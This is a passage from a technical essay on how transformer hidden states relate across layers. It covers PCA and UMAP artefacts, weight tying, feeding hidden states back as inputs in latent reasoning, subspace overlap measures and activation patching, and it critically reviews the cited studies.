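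The outlier from the recipe and an outlier from the table were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08, yet they nearly coincided in the plot. UMAP's loss penalises such overlaps, but the software estimates the repulsion from randomly drawn pairs, which may rarely or never include a particular pair. Overlap in a UMAP plot is therefore not evidence that two vectors are similar, particularly for isolated points.

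Fitting on 500,000 outputs instead of 100,000 nearly always produced extreme outliers. Ning and colleagues spent a day adjusting the settings without solving the problem, and they don't have a good explanation for it. They ruled out vectors of nearly zero length, whose directions would be meaningless, as the cause.

One possible cause is that a larger sample lets a small group of similar outputs fill one another's neighbour lists. A sample of 100,000 would include only two or three of the 137 outputs from the table, so most of their neighbours would come from the main cloud. A sample of 500,000 would include about 12, nearly enough to fill a list of 15. With few links to the main cloud, little would keep the group near it. If this is right, increasing the number of neighbours along with the sample size should reduce the outliers.

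### When PCA and UMAP agree or disagree

By the one-way rule, the layers occupy different regions if PCA separates them, even if UMAP does not. When UMAP doesn't separate them, this suggests that the shifts between layers are small compared with the distances between tokens. Huang and colleagues' two plots are therefore compatible, and there was no need to treat the UMAP plot as simply a failure of the method.

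If UMAP separates the layers and PCA does not, the layers may differ in directions that the first two principal components leave out, or along a curved boundary. The separation could also be an artefact. Training a classifier in the full space and testing it on new texts can help show whether it is. A linear classifier would miss a curved boundary, so a second classifier should also be tried, one that predicts a state's layer from its nearest neighbours after copies of the same token are removed.

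Agreement between two plots is most useful when they have different weaknesses. Ning and colleagues' PCA and UMAP plots both separate attention outputs from MLP outputs. Averaging might explain the separation in the PCA plots, but not in the UMAP plots, which show individual outputs. The two kinds of output therefore probably differ, although in GPT-2 much of the difference could still come from the learned constants.

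Neither kind of agreement shows whether the layers have different spans. In the artificial example, all 13 layers have the same span. Increasing the shift between them from 3.4 to 100 would not change those spans, but each state's nearest neighbours would all come from its own layer, and UMAP would group the states by layer instead of by token.

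## Whether input embeddings lie apart from later hidden states

Layer 0 is the most likely to be distinct from the others. A layer-0 state is a row copied from the embedding table, so the surrounding text does not affect it. In Llama and Qwen models, which add no position vectors, every "the" in every document starts as the same vector. GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 position vectors to the row, which allows about 51 million different starting states. One can recognise a layer-0 state by looking it up, so layer 0 is trivially distinct in the weakest sense.

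Input embeddings are also usually short. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) reports that their average length in Qwen3-1.7B is about 3, compared with about 45 for the last hidden states. The larger figure probably comes from the final normalisation, which rescales each vector of 2,048 numbers to a length of √2048, or about 45, before applying the learned scales.

The input embeddings seem to vary along very many directions, including those that later layers use most. Quemy's 16 pooled components kept only 12% of the variance at layer 0 of Pythia-160M, but 16 random directions out of 768 would keep only about 2%. The low percentage is therefore not good evidence that the embeddings vary along directions of their own.

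### What weight tying does and does not require

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended using one table as both embedding and unembedding (weight tying). This saves the largest share of parameters in small models, since the two tables make up 73% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model but 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the models with tied weights, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among those without. Qwen3 models have tied weights up to 4 billion parameters and separate tables from 8 billion.

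One might expect tying to put the last hidden states near the input embeddings, but it doesn't have to. A last hidden state h gives token v the score e(v) · h, where e(v) is the token's row in the table. If we add the same vector c to every row, the score becomes

(e(v) + c) · h = e(v) · h + c · h

For a given hidden state, adding the same vector to every row of the output embedding matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. These probabilities depend on the differences between rows, such as e(cat) − e(dog), rather than on where the embeddings are centred. A tied model has to use the same differences to tell tokens apart at the input, so tying constrains the differences between embeddings more than where the embeddings lie.

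Without weight tying, a model's input and output embeddings can use very different coordinates. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. In the untied model, the input and output vectors of the same token had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, so they were almost at right angles. The best rotation raised this to 0.44, and the best linear map raised it to 0.57. With random vectors, a linear map scored on the tokens used to fit it would reach about 0.2. The two embedding tables therefore share some structure but encode it along different directions.

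The tied table resembled the untied model's output table (0.72 after a linear map) more than its input table (0.53). Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to the output side's larger share of the shared table's gradient during training, about 70% over the first 1,000 steps. When they multiplied the input side's gradient by five, the table moved only slightly towards the untied input table. The two OLMo models differ in training data as well as in tying, and there is only one run of each. In a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia, the tied table was also closer to the untied output table than to the input table.

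At the input layer, the tuned lens decoded predictions less accurately in the tied OLMo than in the untied one, with a remaining error of about 9.2 bits compared with 7.0, even though the output side mostly shapes a tied embedding table. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that tying makes the embeddings less suitable for the early layers. Part of the gap may come from how the lens is trained. If its matrix starts as the identity, as in the original tuned lens, at layer 0 of a tied model it initially predicts the token just read, which is rarely the next one. Both lenses trained for the same number of steps, so the tied model's lens may have been further from convergence when training ended.

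### The ring in GPT-2

When Huang and colleagues added layer 0 to their plots of GPT-2, PCA and UMAP both showed what looked like a ring. They suggested that the shared embedding table might be the cause, since the model takes its input vectors from this table and compares its last hidden state with the same table at the end. They called this speculation because the ring did not appear in GPT-2 XL.

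GPT-2 XL ties its weights too, so tying can't be enough to produce a ring. Tying also gives little reason to expect one, because the first and last states at a given position represent different tokens. For example, at "New" in "New York", the layer 0 state represents "New", while the last state should favour "York". PCA can also bend a sequence of layers into an arc without tying.

Another possible cause is the part of the hidden state that all tokens share, which is larger in the first and last layers of GPT-2 small than in between. If this part points in similar directions in those layers, a PCA of rescaled states could put them on the same side of the plot. In GPT-2 XL, layer 0 supplies one of 49 sets of states, compared with one of 13 in GPT-2 small, so it has less influence on which plane PCA chooses. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Plotting Pythia-160M would be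 a useful check, because it has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small but separate input and output embedding tables. A ring in that plot would show that tying the tables isn't necessary to produce one.

Whatever produced the ring, its two ends, layers 0 and 12, probably don't coincide in the full space. If Huang and colleagues' classifier couldn't tell these two layers apart, its accuracy could have been at most 12/13, or 92.3%. It could then have reached the reported 92% only by making almost no mistakes on the other eleven layers, including between neighbours.

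### How long the input token persists

BLOOM and OPT-125M both tie their weights, so the residual sum offers a simple explanation of why Belrose and colleagues so often saw the logit lens return the token just read. Ignoring normalisation and position vectors, the score of the input token t at layer l is

e(t) · h(l) = ‖e(t)‖² + e(t) · (the sum of the updates so far)

The first term gives the input token a large lead over other tokens. If the embeddings were random vectors of equal length in 768 dimensions, e(t) would give the highest-scoring of 50,000 other tokens only about 15% as much. The input token keeps the highest score until the updates either cancel e(t) or add a stronger component that favors another token.

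In these two models, a direction that represents a token at layer 0 often still represents it past the middle of the network. This is good evidence that layer 0 shares coordinates with later layers, although their hidden states could still lie in different regions because their means differ.

Logit-lens readings from GPT-2's earliest layers were often nonsense even though its input and output embeddings are tied, which fits Lad and colleagues' view that the first layer converts the embedding into other coordinates. In an untied model, the logit lens could fail to show the input token even if its embedding were still intact. In the untied OLMo, for example, a token's input and output vectors are almost at right angles, so the input token would lose nearly all the advantage that tied weights give it. Comparing hidden states with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding would be a fairer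 test of whether the embedding persists.

### Feeding the last hidden state back in

To generate text, a model normally uses its last hidden state to choose a token, then takes that token's embedding as the next input. Some "latent reasoning" methods skip the choice and feed in the hidden state, or a vector computed from it. These methods provide a practical test of how far input embeddings lie from last hidden states. The state and the embedding it replaces also correspond to the same token, since the state contains the model's prediction for that position.

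| What the model needs to use the state | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The early layers can handle states from the last layer's region, in largely the same coordinates |
| Rescaling | The regions differ in length, but the spans and coordinates may agree |
| A linear map | The coordinates differ, the spans differ, or both |
| Further training | Little about the original model, because training can change both ends |

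An update of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. An update of length 3 at right angles to the vector turns an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B embedding by 45 degrees, but a fed-back state of length 45 by only about 4 degrees.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tested the best-known method, Coconut, on GPT-2. Coconut feeds the last hidden state directly back as the next input, after the final normalisation has limited its length. Training proceeded in stages, each replacing more of the written reasoning steps with fed-back states. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, Coconut reached 34.1%, compared with 19.1% for a GPT-2 trained to answer without reasoning steps and 44.1% for one trained with written steps. GPT-2 can therefore learn to use such states, but the result doesn't show that it could use them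 before this training.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts a small two-layer network and a normalisation step between the last hidden state and the next input. GPT-2's score rose to 43.7%, but *CODI* also changes the training objective, so the added network and normalisation may not be the reason for the improvement.

*Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that feeding raw hidden states back in as inputs makes the generated text worse. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, training Qwen3-1.7B this way diverged within the first pass over the data. That model ties its input and output embeddings, so tying alone does not ensure that last hidden states work as inputs. But the training, unlike Coconut's, also required every intermediate state to predict part of the answer, so the mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings may not be the only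 cause.

### Rescaling and linear maps

*Fill the GAP* (2026) examined Monet-7B, a model for images and text that had already been trained with hidden states fed back as input. Those states were about 4.7 times as long as the image embeddings the model normally receives, and rescaling them improved its results without further training. Length was therefore part of the problem, but this experiment can't show whether rescaling would be enough for a model that hadn't been trained with fed-back states.

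Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, derived a linear map that also needs no training. They treat a last hidden state as a weighted sum of output vectors and look for the same weighted sum of input vectors. With W_in and W_out for the two tables, and β for the length of a hidden state relative to an average input embedding, their map is

W_a = (1/β) (W_outᵀ W_out)⁻¹ W_outᵀ W_in

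apart from a small term for numerical stability. If the tables are the same, everything after 1/β cancels and the map only divides the state by β. If they differ, it also changes directions.

They tested the map in systems where several copies of a model work on a question in turn. Each copy takes up to 80 latent steps and passes its stored attention data to the next, and the last copy writes the answer. Adding the map improved accuracy by 2.3–5.3% on three benchmarks. So models without extra training could make some use of raw states, or at least work despite them, but they did better with states converted to resemble input embeddings.

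The map has no constant term, so it can't remove a mean offset. This may matter little in Qwen3, where the states from the latent steps had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. If those states are scaled to unit length, their mean has a length of about 0.3, compared with about 0.94 in the final layer of GPT-2 small.

Zou and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison of tied and untied models. With the copies working in sequence, their system averaged 1.3 points higher across six benchmarks than one that communicated in text when both used Qwen3-4B, which ties its weights. The advantage was 1.1 points with the untied 8B model and 1.7 with the untied 14B. Tying evidently isn't necessary if a linear map can correct the directions, but the comparison is indirect because the models also differ in size and the attention data contributes to the gains.

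Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, used nearly the same map on three untied models, which took a number of latent steps and then reasoned in writing. The results were mixed:

| Model | Competition problems (AIME 2025) | MATH-500 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.0% → 73.3% | 93.4% → 97.2% | 62.6% → 60.6% |
| 8B Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 33.3% → 30.0% | 82.6% → 79.8% | 39.9% → 41.9% |
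| OLMo3-32B-Think | 60.0% → 60.0% | 97.6% → 93.6% | 61.6% → 60.1% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen's gain there is a single problem. The test is also lenient, because a model that ignored the fed-back states could still solve the problem in writing. But Qwen used about a third fewer steps and tokens on AIME, so the states probably had some effect. When Li and colleagues decoded the states, early ones often gave blanks or line breaks and later ones gave end-of-text markers. They take this as a sign that the states remain connected to the model's normal output, but it is weaker evidence that the states carry out useful reasoning. Running the same number of steps with random or repeated embeddings would help separate the effect of the states' content from that of the extra computation.

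### Staying close to the embedding table

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Thinking* that the mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings is hard to overcome, even with extensive retraining, in models above about 7 billion parameters, which usually have separate input and output embedding tables. The results with linear maps on Qwen3-14B count against this. Instead of hidden states, their method feeds in an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Without any training, this raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3%.

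These averages lie between rows of the input table, so they need no change of coordinates. The early layers can evidently use vectors that aren't exact rows. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument for points near token embeddings, but cautions that arbitrary points aren't necessarily useful. Zhang and colleagues still had to stop the latent phase early in some cases, because a long run of unfamiliar inputs can make the output collapse into repetition.

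Even if the remaining difference between the two regions is small, errors can build up over many steps. Choosing a token always returns the model to an exact row of the embedding table, but a fed-back vector can be slightly off, which makes the next hidden state slightly off too. A conversion that works for one step may therefore fail over a hundred. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes this build-up over tens to hundreds of steps and addresses it by training the model on its own fed-back vectors.

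Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, trained models of 1 billion parameters to combine each last state with the chosen token's embedding. They used this feedback only in the last quarter of training. A model trained with only one round of feedback became unstable over longer runs, but including two rounds in 3% of the training batches kept it stable for at least 30 rounds. They tied the weights so that the model would not have to learn a large rotation between its last states and its inputs, but did not test an untied version. The two OLMo-1B models, one tied and one untied, would be suitable for a first comparison. If tying aligns the coordinates, rescaling should help the tied model nearly as much as a fitted linear map, while the untied model should need the map.

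## Measuring overlap in the full space and testing whether it matters to the model

Plots and layer classifiers respond mainly to where a layer's states lie, so they are weak evidence about the subspaces those states span. Comparing the spans directly takes only a little linear algebra and no projection to two dimensions. Finding out whether any difference matters to the model takes a separate test, which involves looking at the weights or changing the hidden states and watching the output.

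### Comparing two layers directly

The measurement uses hidden states from every layer for some tens of thousands of tokens. It leaves out first tokens and takes the last layer's state before the final normalisation. Subtracting each layer's mean removes the offsets. PCA on each layer separately then gives the k directions of greatest variance, which form the columns of a matrix V(l). For GPT-2 small, this matrix is 768 by k.

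Two subspaces of k dimensions have k principal angles. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give the standard definition. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. No search is necessary, because the cosines of the angles are the singular values of V(l)ᵀV(m). A convenient summary is the mean squared cosine,

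overlap(l, m) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

This treats all k directions alike, even if the first has a thousand times the variance of the last. A second measure weights them by variance. With C(m) for the covariance of layer m,

captured(l, m) = trace(V(l)ᵀ C(m) V(l)) / trace(C(m))

is the share of layer m's variance that lies along layer l's directions. No k directions can capture more than layer m's own top k, so we should divide by what those capture. If layer 9's own 50 directions hold 80% of its variance and layer 6's directions hold 72% of it, the ratio is 0.9.

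With k = 1, Cloud A scores 1 on both measures and Cloud B scores 0. In Cloud C the disc has no widest direction, so sampling noise determines which direction PCA returns, and the overlap between the two layers could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The captured variance is still right, because every direction in a disc holds half its variance. Real layers have the same problem at the cut-off if the 50th and 51st directions have nearly equal variance, since a different sample may reverse their order.

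A single outlier dimension shared by both layers adds only 1/50 to the overlap when k is 50, but it could account for most of the captured variance. It is therefore worth computing both measures with and without such dimensions.

### Chance level and ceiling

Random subspaces are not perpendicular. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the expected mean squared cosine is k/d, which is 0.065 for k = 50 and d = 768. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive the variance, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 here, so random subspaces will rarely score above 0.071. Individual angles can be misleading, because with so many directions to choose from, the closest directions in two such subspaces are only about 60 degrees apart. A random k-dimensional subspace also captures k/d of a layer's variance on average.

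This chance level is too low if hidden states vary in only part of the space. Suppose the states of all layers vary within the same 200 dimensions, and each layer's top 50 directions are chosen at random within them. The expected overlap is then 50/200, or 0.25, which is well above 0.065 even though the layers share nothing beyond those 200 dimensions.

The ceiling is the overlap between a layer's top directions computed from one half of the texts and those computed from the other half. If it is 0.90 for layer 6, an overlap of 0.88 between layers 6 and 7 is no evidence that they differ. The comparison between layers should also take layer 6 from one half and layer 7 from the other. The residual stream carries each token's peculiarities from layer to layer, so using the same texts for both would make the layers look too similar. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) found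 that subspaces for different model behaviours were stable when the data were resampled, and that their stability was far above the random baseline.

Some overlap arises simply because each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Suppose every layer adds the same amount of variance along new directions, perpendicular to all earlier ones. Layer 3's span then lies inside layer 9's. If we keep all the directions, layer 9's capture 100% of layer 3's variance, while layer 3's capture only a third of layer 9's. We should therefore compute the captured variance both ways. If a later layer's directions capture much of an earlier layer's variance, but the earlier layer's capture little of the later one's, that would suggest that layers keep the old directions and add new ones.

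### Differences between texts

The kind of text also affects which directions a layer uses. tailcalled, whose forum post reports a different subspace for each text, pooled the states from all layers of Llama 3 8B for one text at a time. tailcalled then restricted every layer's update to the n strongest directions and raised n until the model gave the text its original probability. One short passage about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 dimensions.

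The overlap between four texts treated this way matched that of random subspaces of the same sizes to within about 1%. tailcalled describes the finding as "kind of a null result". For sizes n₁ and n₂, the squared cosines of random subspaces add up to n₁n₂/d, so two texts needing 2,000 dimensions each would share the equivalent of 977. But the passage has only about 70 tokens, so 32 layers supply some 2,300 states, and the 1,886 directions are most of those that so few states can span. Many of these directions must be weak and poorly determined, which would be enough to bring the overlap closer to chance.

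A comparison of layers can account for the effect of the text by also measuring how much the same layer's directions overlap between two kinds of text, such as film reviews and news. If layer 6's directions on reviews overlap less with its directions on news than with layer 9's directions on reviews, then changing the text changes the directions more than moving from layer 6 to layer 9 does.

### Principal angles between all layers of one model

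Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, computed principal angles between the subspaces of every pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B. They built the subspaces from sparse autoencoders rather than PCA, with a separate dictionary for each layer. Most dictionary entries are active for few tokens, and each layer's subspace was the span of the entries active for more than a fifth of tokens.

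The median angles showed three groups of layers. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, layers 10 to 22 had similar subspaces that differed from those of the early layers, and the last few layers differed from both. These groups are evidence against both a separate subspace for every layer and a single subspace for the whole model. *Emergent Structured Representations* also found high overlap among middle layers but, unlike in Gemma, low overlap among early layers. That study used other models and the main directions of variation, so the two results do not directly conflict.

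These subspaces cover only what is active much of the time, such as a token's position in its sentence, but they seem to be real features of the stream. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed one of them from the states of layer 25 and trained a new dictionary on what remained, that dictionary had very few frequently active entries. Removing the span of an equally large set of rarer entries did not have that effect.

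### Pooled PCA

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) ran one PCA on the states of all layers together. They used six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B and Gemma 3 27B, and gave each model 200 prompts per task for six tasks. Each prompt contained five worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and a question. After scaling every state to length 1 and subtracting the overall mean, they found that 30 components held 40–90% of the variance, in spaces of around 5,000 dimensions.

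Much of this apparently strong evidence for a shared space could come from offsets between layers. The means of Llama's 32 layers can differ along up to 31 directions, so 30 components could in principle consist almost entirely of differences between layer means. The prompts were also very uniform. They all repeat the same markers before questions and answers, and few directions are enough to represent a small set of frequent tokens.

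Centring each layer first would make the result much more informative. If the 32 centred layers had perpendicular spans, 30 components would be less than one direction per layer, so they could hold 40% or more of the variance only if one or two directions dominated many of the layers. Without that dominance, a figure that high would mean that layers vary along common directions.

### Readout subspaces and three phases

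*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares layers by the directions that a tuned lens corrects. The researchers trained lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each lens's matrix as I + A(l), so that A(l) is zero if no linear correction is needed. A layer's "readout subspace" is the k input directions that A(l) amplifies most, and the score for two neighbouring layers is the mean cosine of the principal angles between their readout subspaces.

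In all eight models this score rose over the early layers, stayed nearly level and then fell. On average the three phases covered 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the depth. Larger models had a longer middle phase, while the number of layers in the first and last phases stayed roughly constant. The boundaries were stable across different values of k. However, the method puts one boundary in each half of the curve, so it would divide any single hump into three phases.

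The chance level is higher for a mean cosine than for a mean squared cosine. At k = 15% of d, random subspaces have a mean squared cosine of 0.15 but a mean cosine of about 0.33, and at k = 50% of d the mean cosine is about 0.64. The rise and fall of the curve doesn't depend on the chance level, but a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without it.

A readout subspace also differs from the span of a layer's states. It omits any direction that already has its final meaning, even if the states vary widely along it, because A doesn't change that direction. The decline at the end has at least two explanations. The subspace may turn towards the output directions, as Lombardo and colleagues propose, or the lens may have less left to correct in the last layers, so that A is small and noise largely determines its strongest directions. The score doesn't depend on the size of A, so it can't distinguish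 between these explanations, but two lenses trained on different halves of the data would supply the missing ceiling.

In their results for the middle phase, the tuned lens's top prediction matched the model's own about 56% of the time, compared with 3–10% for the logit lens. In the last phase, the logit lens reached 30–50%. The middle layers of these models therefore contain much of the final prediction in coordinates that the unembedding can't decode directly. Some of the gap between the lenses may be due to the tuned lens's constant term, which accounted for most of its early advantage in Anthropic's measurements.

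Lombardo and colleagues report figures between about 20% and 33% for the tuned lens at layer 1, and infer from this success that candidate answers are present from the start. A simpler possibility is that the lens has learned which token usually follows the current one. It could predict "York" from "New" without any contribution from the layers.

### Neighbours, dimension and similarity

Other studies compare layers without asking which directions they use. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani et al., 2023) tracked two such measures through transformers trained on protein sequences and images. Neighbour overlap is the share of a point's nearest neighbours that are the same at two layers. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud around a typical point. The intrinsic dimension rose in the first layers and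 then fell considerably in the middle ones.

In later studies of language models, *Layers at Similar Depths* compared neighbours, and Lombardo and colleagues tracked effective rank, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions. Effective rank rose during the first phase and then levelled off, with a small dip in one of the smaller models.

Low neighbour overlap means the two layers differ by more than a shift or rotation, but high overlap doesn't show whether they have the same span or coordinates. If we match the points of the two layers one to one, all three toy clouds have a neighbour overlap of 1, even Cloud B, where the layers' spans are perpendicular. The intrinsic dimension is also the same in both layers of each cloud, at one for A and B and two for C.

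Centred kernel alignment, which also ignores rotation, has the same limitation. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how much of this similarity comes from addition. If every layer adds an update with the same covariance, uncorrelated with all the others, the similarity between layers l and m (with l the earlier) is l/m. Layers 11 and 12 then score 0.92 and layers 3 and 9 score 0.33, without any coordination between layers. They combine the similarities of all pairs into an "effective depth" that is 1 if all L layers are the same and L if they are unrelated. Uncorrelated updates give

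2L / (L + 1)

which is below 2 however many layers the model has.

Gahtan and colleagues averaged the states of each of 10,000 passages and applied the measure to 16 language models. Fifteen had an effective depth 20–44% below this value, so their layers are more alike than uncorrelated updates would make them. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once they scaled each token's state to unit length before averaging. Most of the shortfall comes from updates that correlate with one another. They warn against concluding that the models waste their depth, since a running sum normally produces a low value.

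### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues reconstructed the states of the Pythia models and GPT-2 small from their shared dictionaries, leaving 8–11% of the variance unexplained. They report that this is comparable to the error from training a separate dictionary for each layer.

Good reconstruction does not prove that the layers share anything. A dictionary of 49,152 entries could reserve 4,096 for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. To check, they treated the layer at which an entry is active as a random quantity and split its variance:

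total variance = variance within entries + variance between entries

The variance within entries would be zero if each entry were active at only one layer, and would equal the total variance if all entries were equally active at every layer. The measured variance within entries was 54–88% of the total, so layers reuse entries heavily, and this share tended to rise with model size.

The spread for one token was only 1–10% of an entry's total spread. Layers that share directions could produce this pattern if each token's content changed as the model processed it. Drifting coordinates could also contribute.

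Correcting for drift with the tuned lens produced two opposite changes and no clear difference overall. On the three Pythia models with available lenses, the share within entries fell to 37–41%, so entries became more specific to particular layers. For a single token, the spread rose relative to each entry's total, as expected from correcting drift. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the total shrank. If the total fell from 70% to 40%, the ratio would rise 1.75-fold even if the spread for single tokens didn't change. Lawson and colleagues describe the increase visible in their plots as modest. A lens trained to predict the next token also isn't trained to align features that don't affect that prediction, so a map fitted to match states at two layers would be a better test.

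### Where layers write and where later layers read

The weights show which directions a layer can write to and which ones later layers respond to. In GPT-2 small, each attention head writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions and computes its queries, keys and values from subspaces of the same size. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the principal angles between these subspaces. The overlap expected by chance is 64/768, or about 0.083.

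Pairings between one head's output and another's inputs differed clearly from chance, while most pairings with an output as the target were close to chance. Some of the strongest links matched known mechanisms. For example, head 11 of layer 4, which attends to the previous token, writes to directions that later induction heads read through their keys. Those heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

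Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended such comparisons to every head and MLP neuron in seven GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia models. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, the score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Its square is an average of squared cosines, weighted by how strongly each component uses each direction, and its chance level is 1/d. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs differed significantly from chance, some because they were strongly coupled and others because they overlapped less than random subspaces would. Heads many layers apart could be coupled, which would be surprising if every layer had its own subspace.

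The two methods disagree about which pairs of heads are most closely linked. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Yamagiwa and colleagues count all 64 directions equally and argue that the weighted score can reflect a few dominant ones. But a direction that a head barely uses probably shouldn't count as much as its strongest one. Yamagiwa and colleagues also note that the weighted score often links heads in distant layers, so the evidence for long-range communication depends partly on the choice of measure.

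The directions that layers read may also change gradually from layer to layer. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) took the strongest input direction of each layer's query, key and MLP input matrices and ran a PCA on the 32 directions for each type of matrix. Three components held more than half of the variance, compared with about a tenth for 32 unrelated directions, so the directions are related across layers. But a random walk would put about 83% of the variance in three components, so the result is consistent with either a gradual turn or a fixed set of directions.

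### Moving a hidden state to another layer

A more direct test is to take the state at layer l, put it into layer m and let the rest of the model run:

h(m) ← T(h(l))

Interpretability researchers call such a replacement activation patching. T can leave the state as it is, rescale it to the typical length at layer m, re-centre it by replacing layer l's mean with layer m's, or apply a linear map fitted to pairs of states from the two layers. The three views predict different results:

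| State moved | Each layer has its own subspace | One shared space | Shared space with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Fails even between neighbours | Works, apart from effects of length and offset | Works between neighbours, worse with distance |
| Rescaled | Still fails | Better, especially between distant layers | Better, but still worse with distance |
| Rescaled and re-centred | Still fails | Nearly as good as a fitted map | Good nearby, poor far away |
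| Fitted linear map | Can work if the information is present | Little further gain | Large gain between distant layers |

Rescaling matters because a state from layer 5 of GPT-2 XL is about a fifth as long as one from layer 41. Without rescaling, layer 41's update would change the direction of the layer 5 state much more than usual.

A fitted map can separate the first view from the third only if we also test it on other layers, as Belrose and colleagues did with the tuned lens. If coordinates drift gradually, a map fitted between layers 3 and 9 should work almost as well between layers 4 and 10.

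*Patchscopes* (2024) reports patching across many combinations of source and target layers, but between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. With an affine map, the patched model's top token was correct in up to 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Patching into early layers of the larger model worked best, and layers at matching depths did better than others. The advantage of matching depths fits drift, since the benefit of a map depended on depth even though each pair of layers could have its own map. But the two models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect them to share coordinates. The results therefore can't establish whether raw or rescaled states would have worked within one model, which is the experiment the table's first three rows need. The nearest substitutes are skipping and looping layers, which move the states of all tokens at once.

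A failed patch is also ambiguous. Putting a token's layer-3 state into layer 9 amounts to skipping the layers in between for that token, so the model may fail because it lacks their results, even if it can read the state perfectly well. A better design moves only one piece of information. Take two prompts, A and B, that differ in a single fact, and change the state of B to

h_B(m) + s (h_A(l) − h_B(l))

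where s corrects for the difference in typical length. Subtracting the two states from layer l cancels that layer's offset and everything else the prompts have in common. If the model then answers as it would for A, layer m and those after it can read the fact in layer l's coordinates. Using this for facts already present at both layers would avoid most of the ambiguity.

The test also needs a control for the size of the change. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) moved states between two runs at the same layer, then replaced each successful patch with vectors of the same length at decreasing cosine similarity to it, down to a random direction. The same series here would show how much error in direction a layer tolerates. If layer 9 still works with a state that is 40 degrees off, a successful raw transfer is compatible with up to about 40 degrees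 of drift.

### Distinct directions that the model ignores

Suppose layer 9's states vary along a direction in which layer 3's states don't. If every later matrix maps that direction to zero, the two layers' spans differ but the model doesn't use the difference. Exact zeros are rare, since an MLP's input matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 rows for 768 dimensions. Directions instead differ in how strongly they affect later computation, and we have to measure that effect.

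Sun, Stolfo and colleagues examined a part of the residual stream that accounts for much of a late state's length but has little direct effect on any token's score, because the unembedding maps it to nearly zero. Removing particular directions from this part still changed the model's confidence in its next-token prediction, which the unembedding's weights alone would not have shown. The effect shrank substantially when they held the final normalisation's scale fixed. These directions evidently work by lengthening the state, so that normalisation shrinks everything else.

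Clear structure can also be irrelevant to a particular computation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The states at the word "August" place the months on a circle, and the circle is present across the layers. One would guess that the model moves six steps around it. To find out what it does, they changed only part of the state. With R for a matrix whose columns are a few perpendicular unit directions, they replaced h with

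h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ comes from a different question. This swaps the information along those directions and leaves the rest alone.

With eight directions, swapping the starting month before the MLP of layer 18 changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. The answer emerged after that MLP, but a circle of answers at the final position became reliable only at layers 22 to 25. In between, the model adds ordinary numbers. For example, it adds six and eight to get 14, which later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the intermediate result into an addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The addition therefore doesn't rely on the circle.

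Conversely, a very small subspace can be essential. Wang used the coupling scores to find two dimensions of the residual stream that matter for copying from earlier text. Deleting them removed 82–96% of this ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. PCA or a search for outlier dimensions would have picked out different directions, so comparing the top 50 principal components of two layers could miss such a pair.

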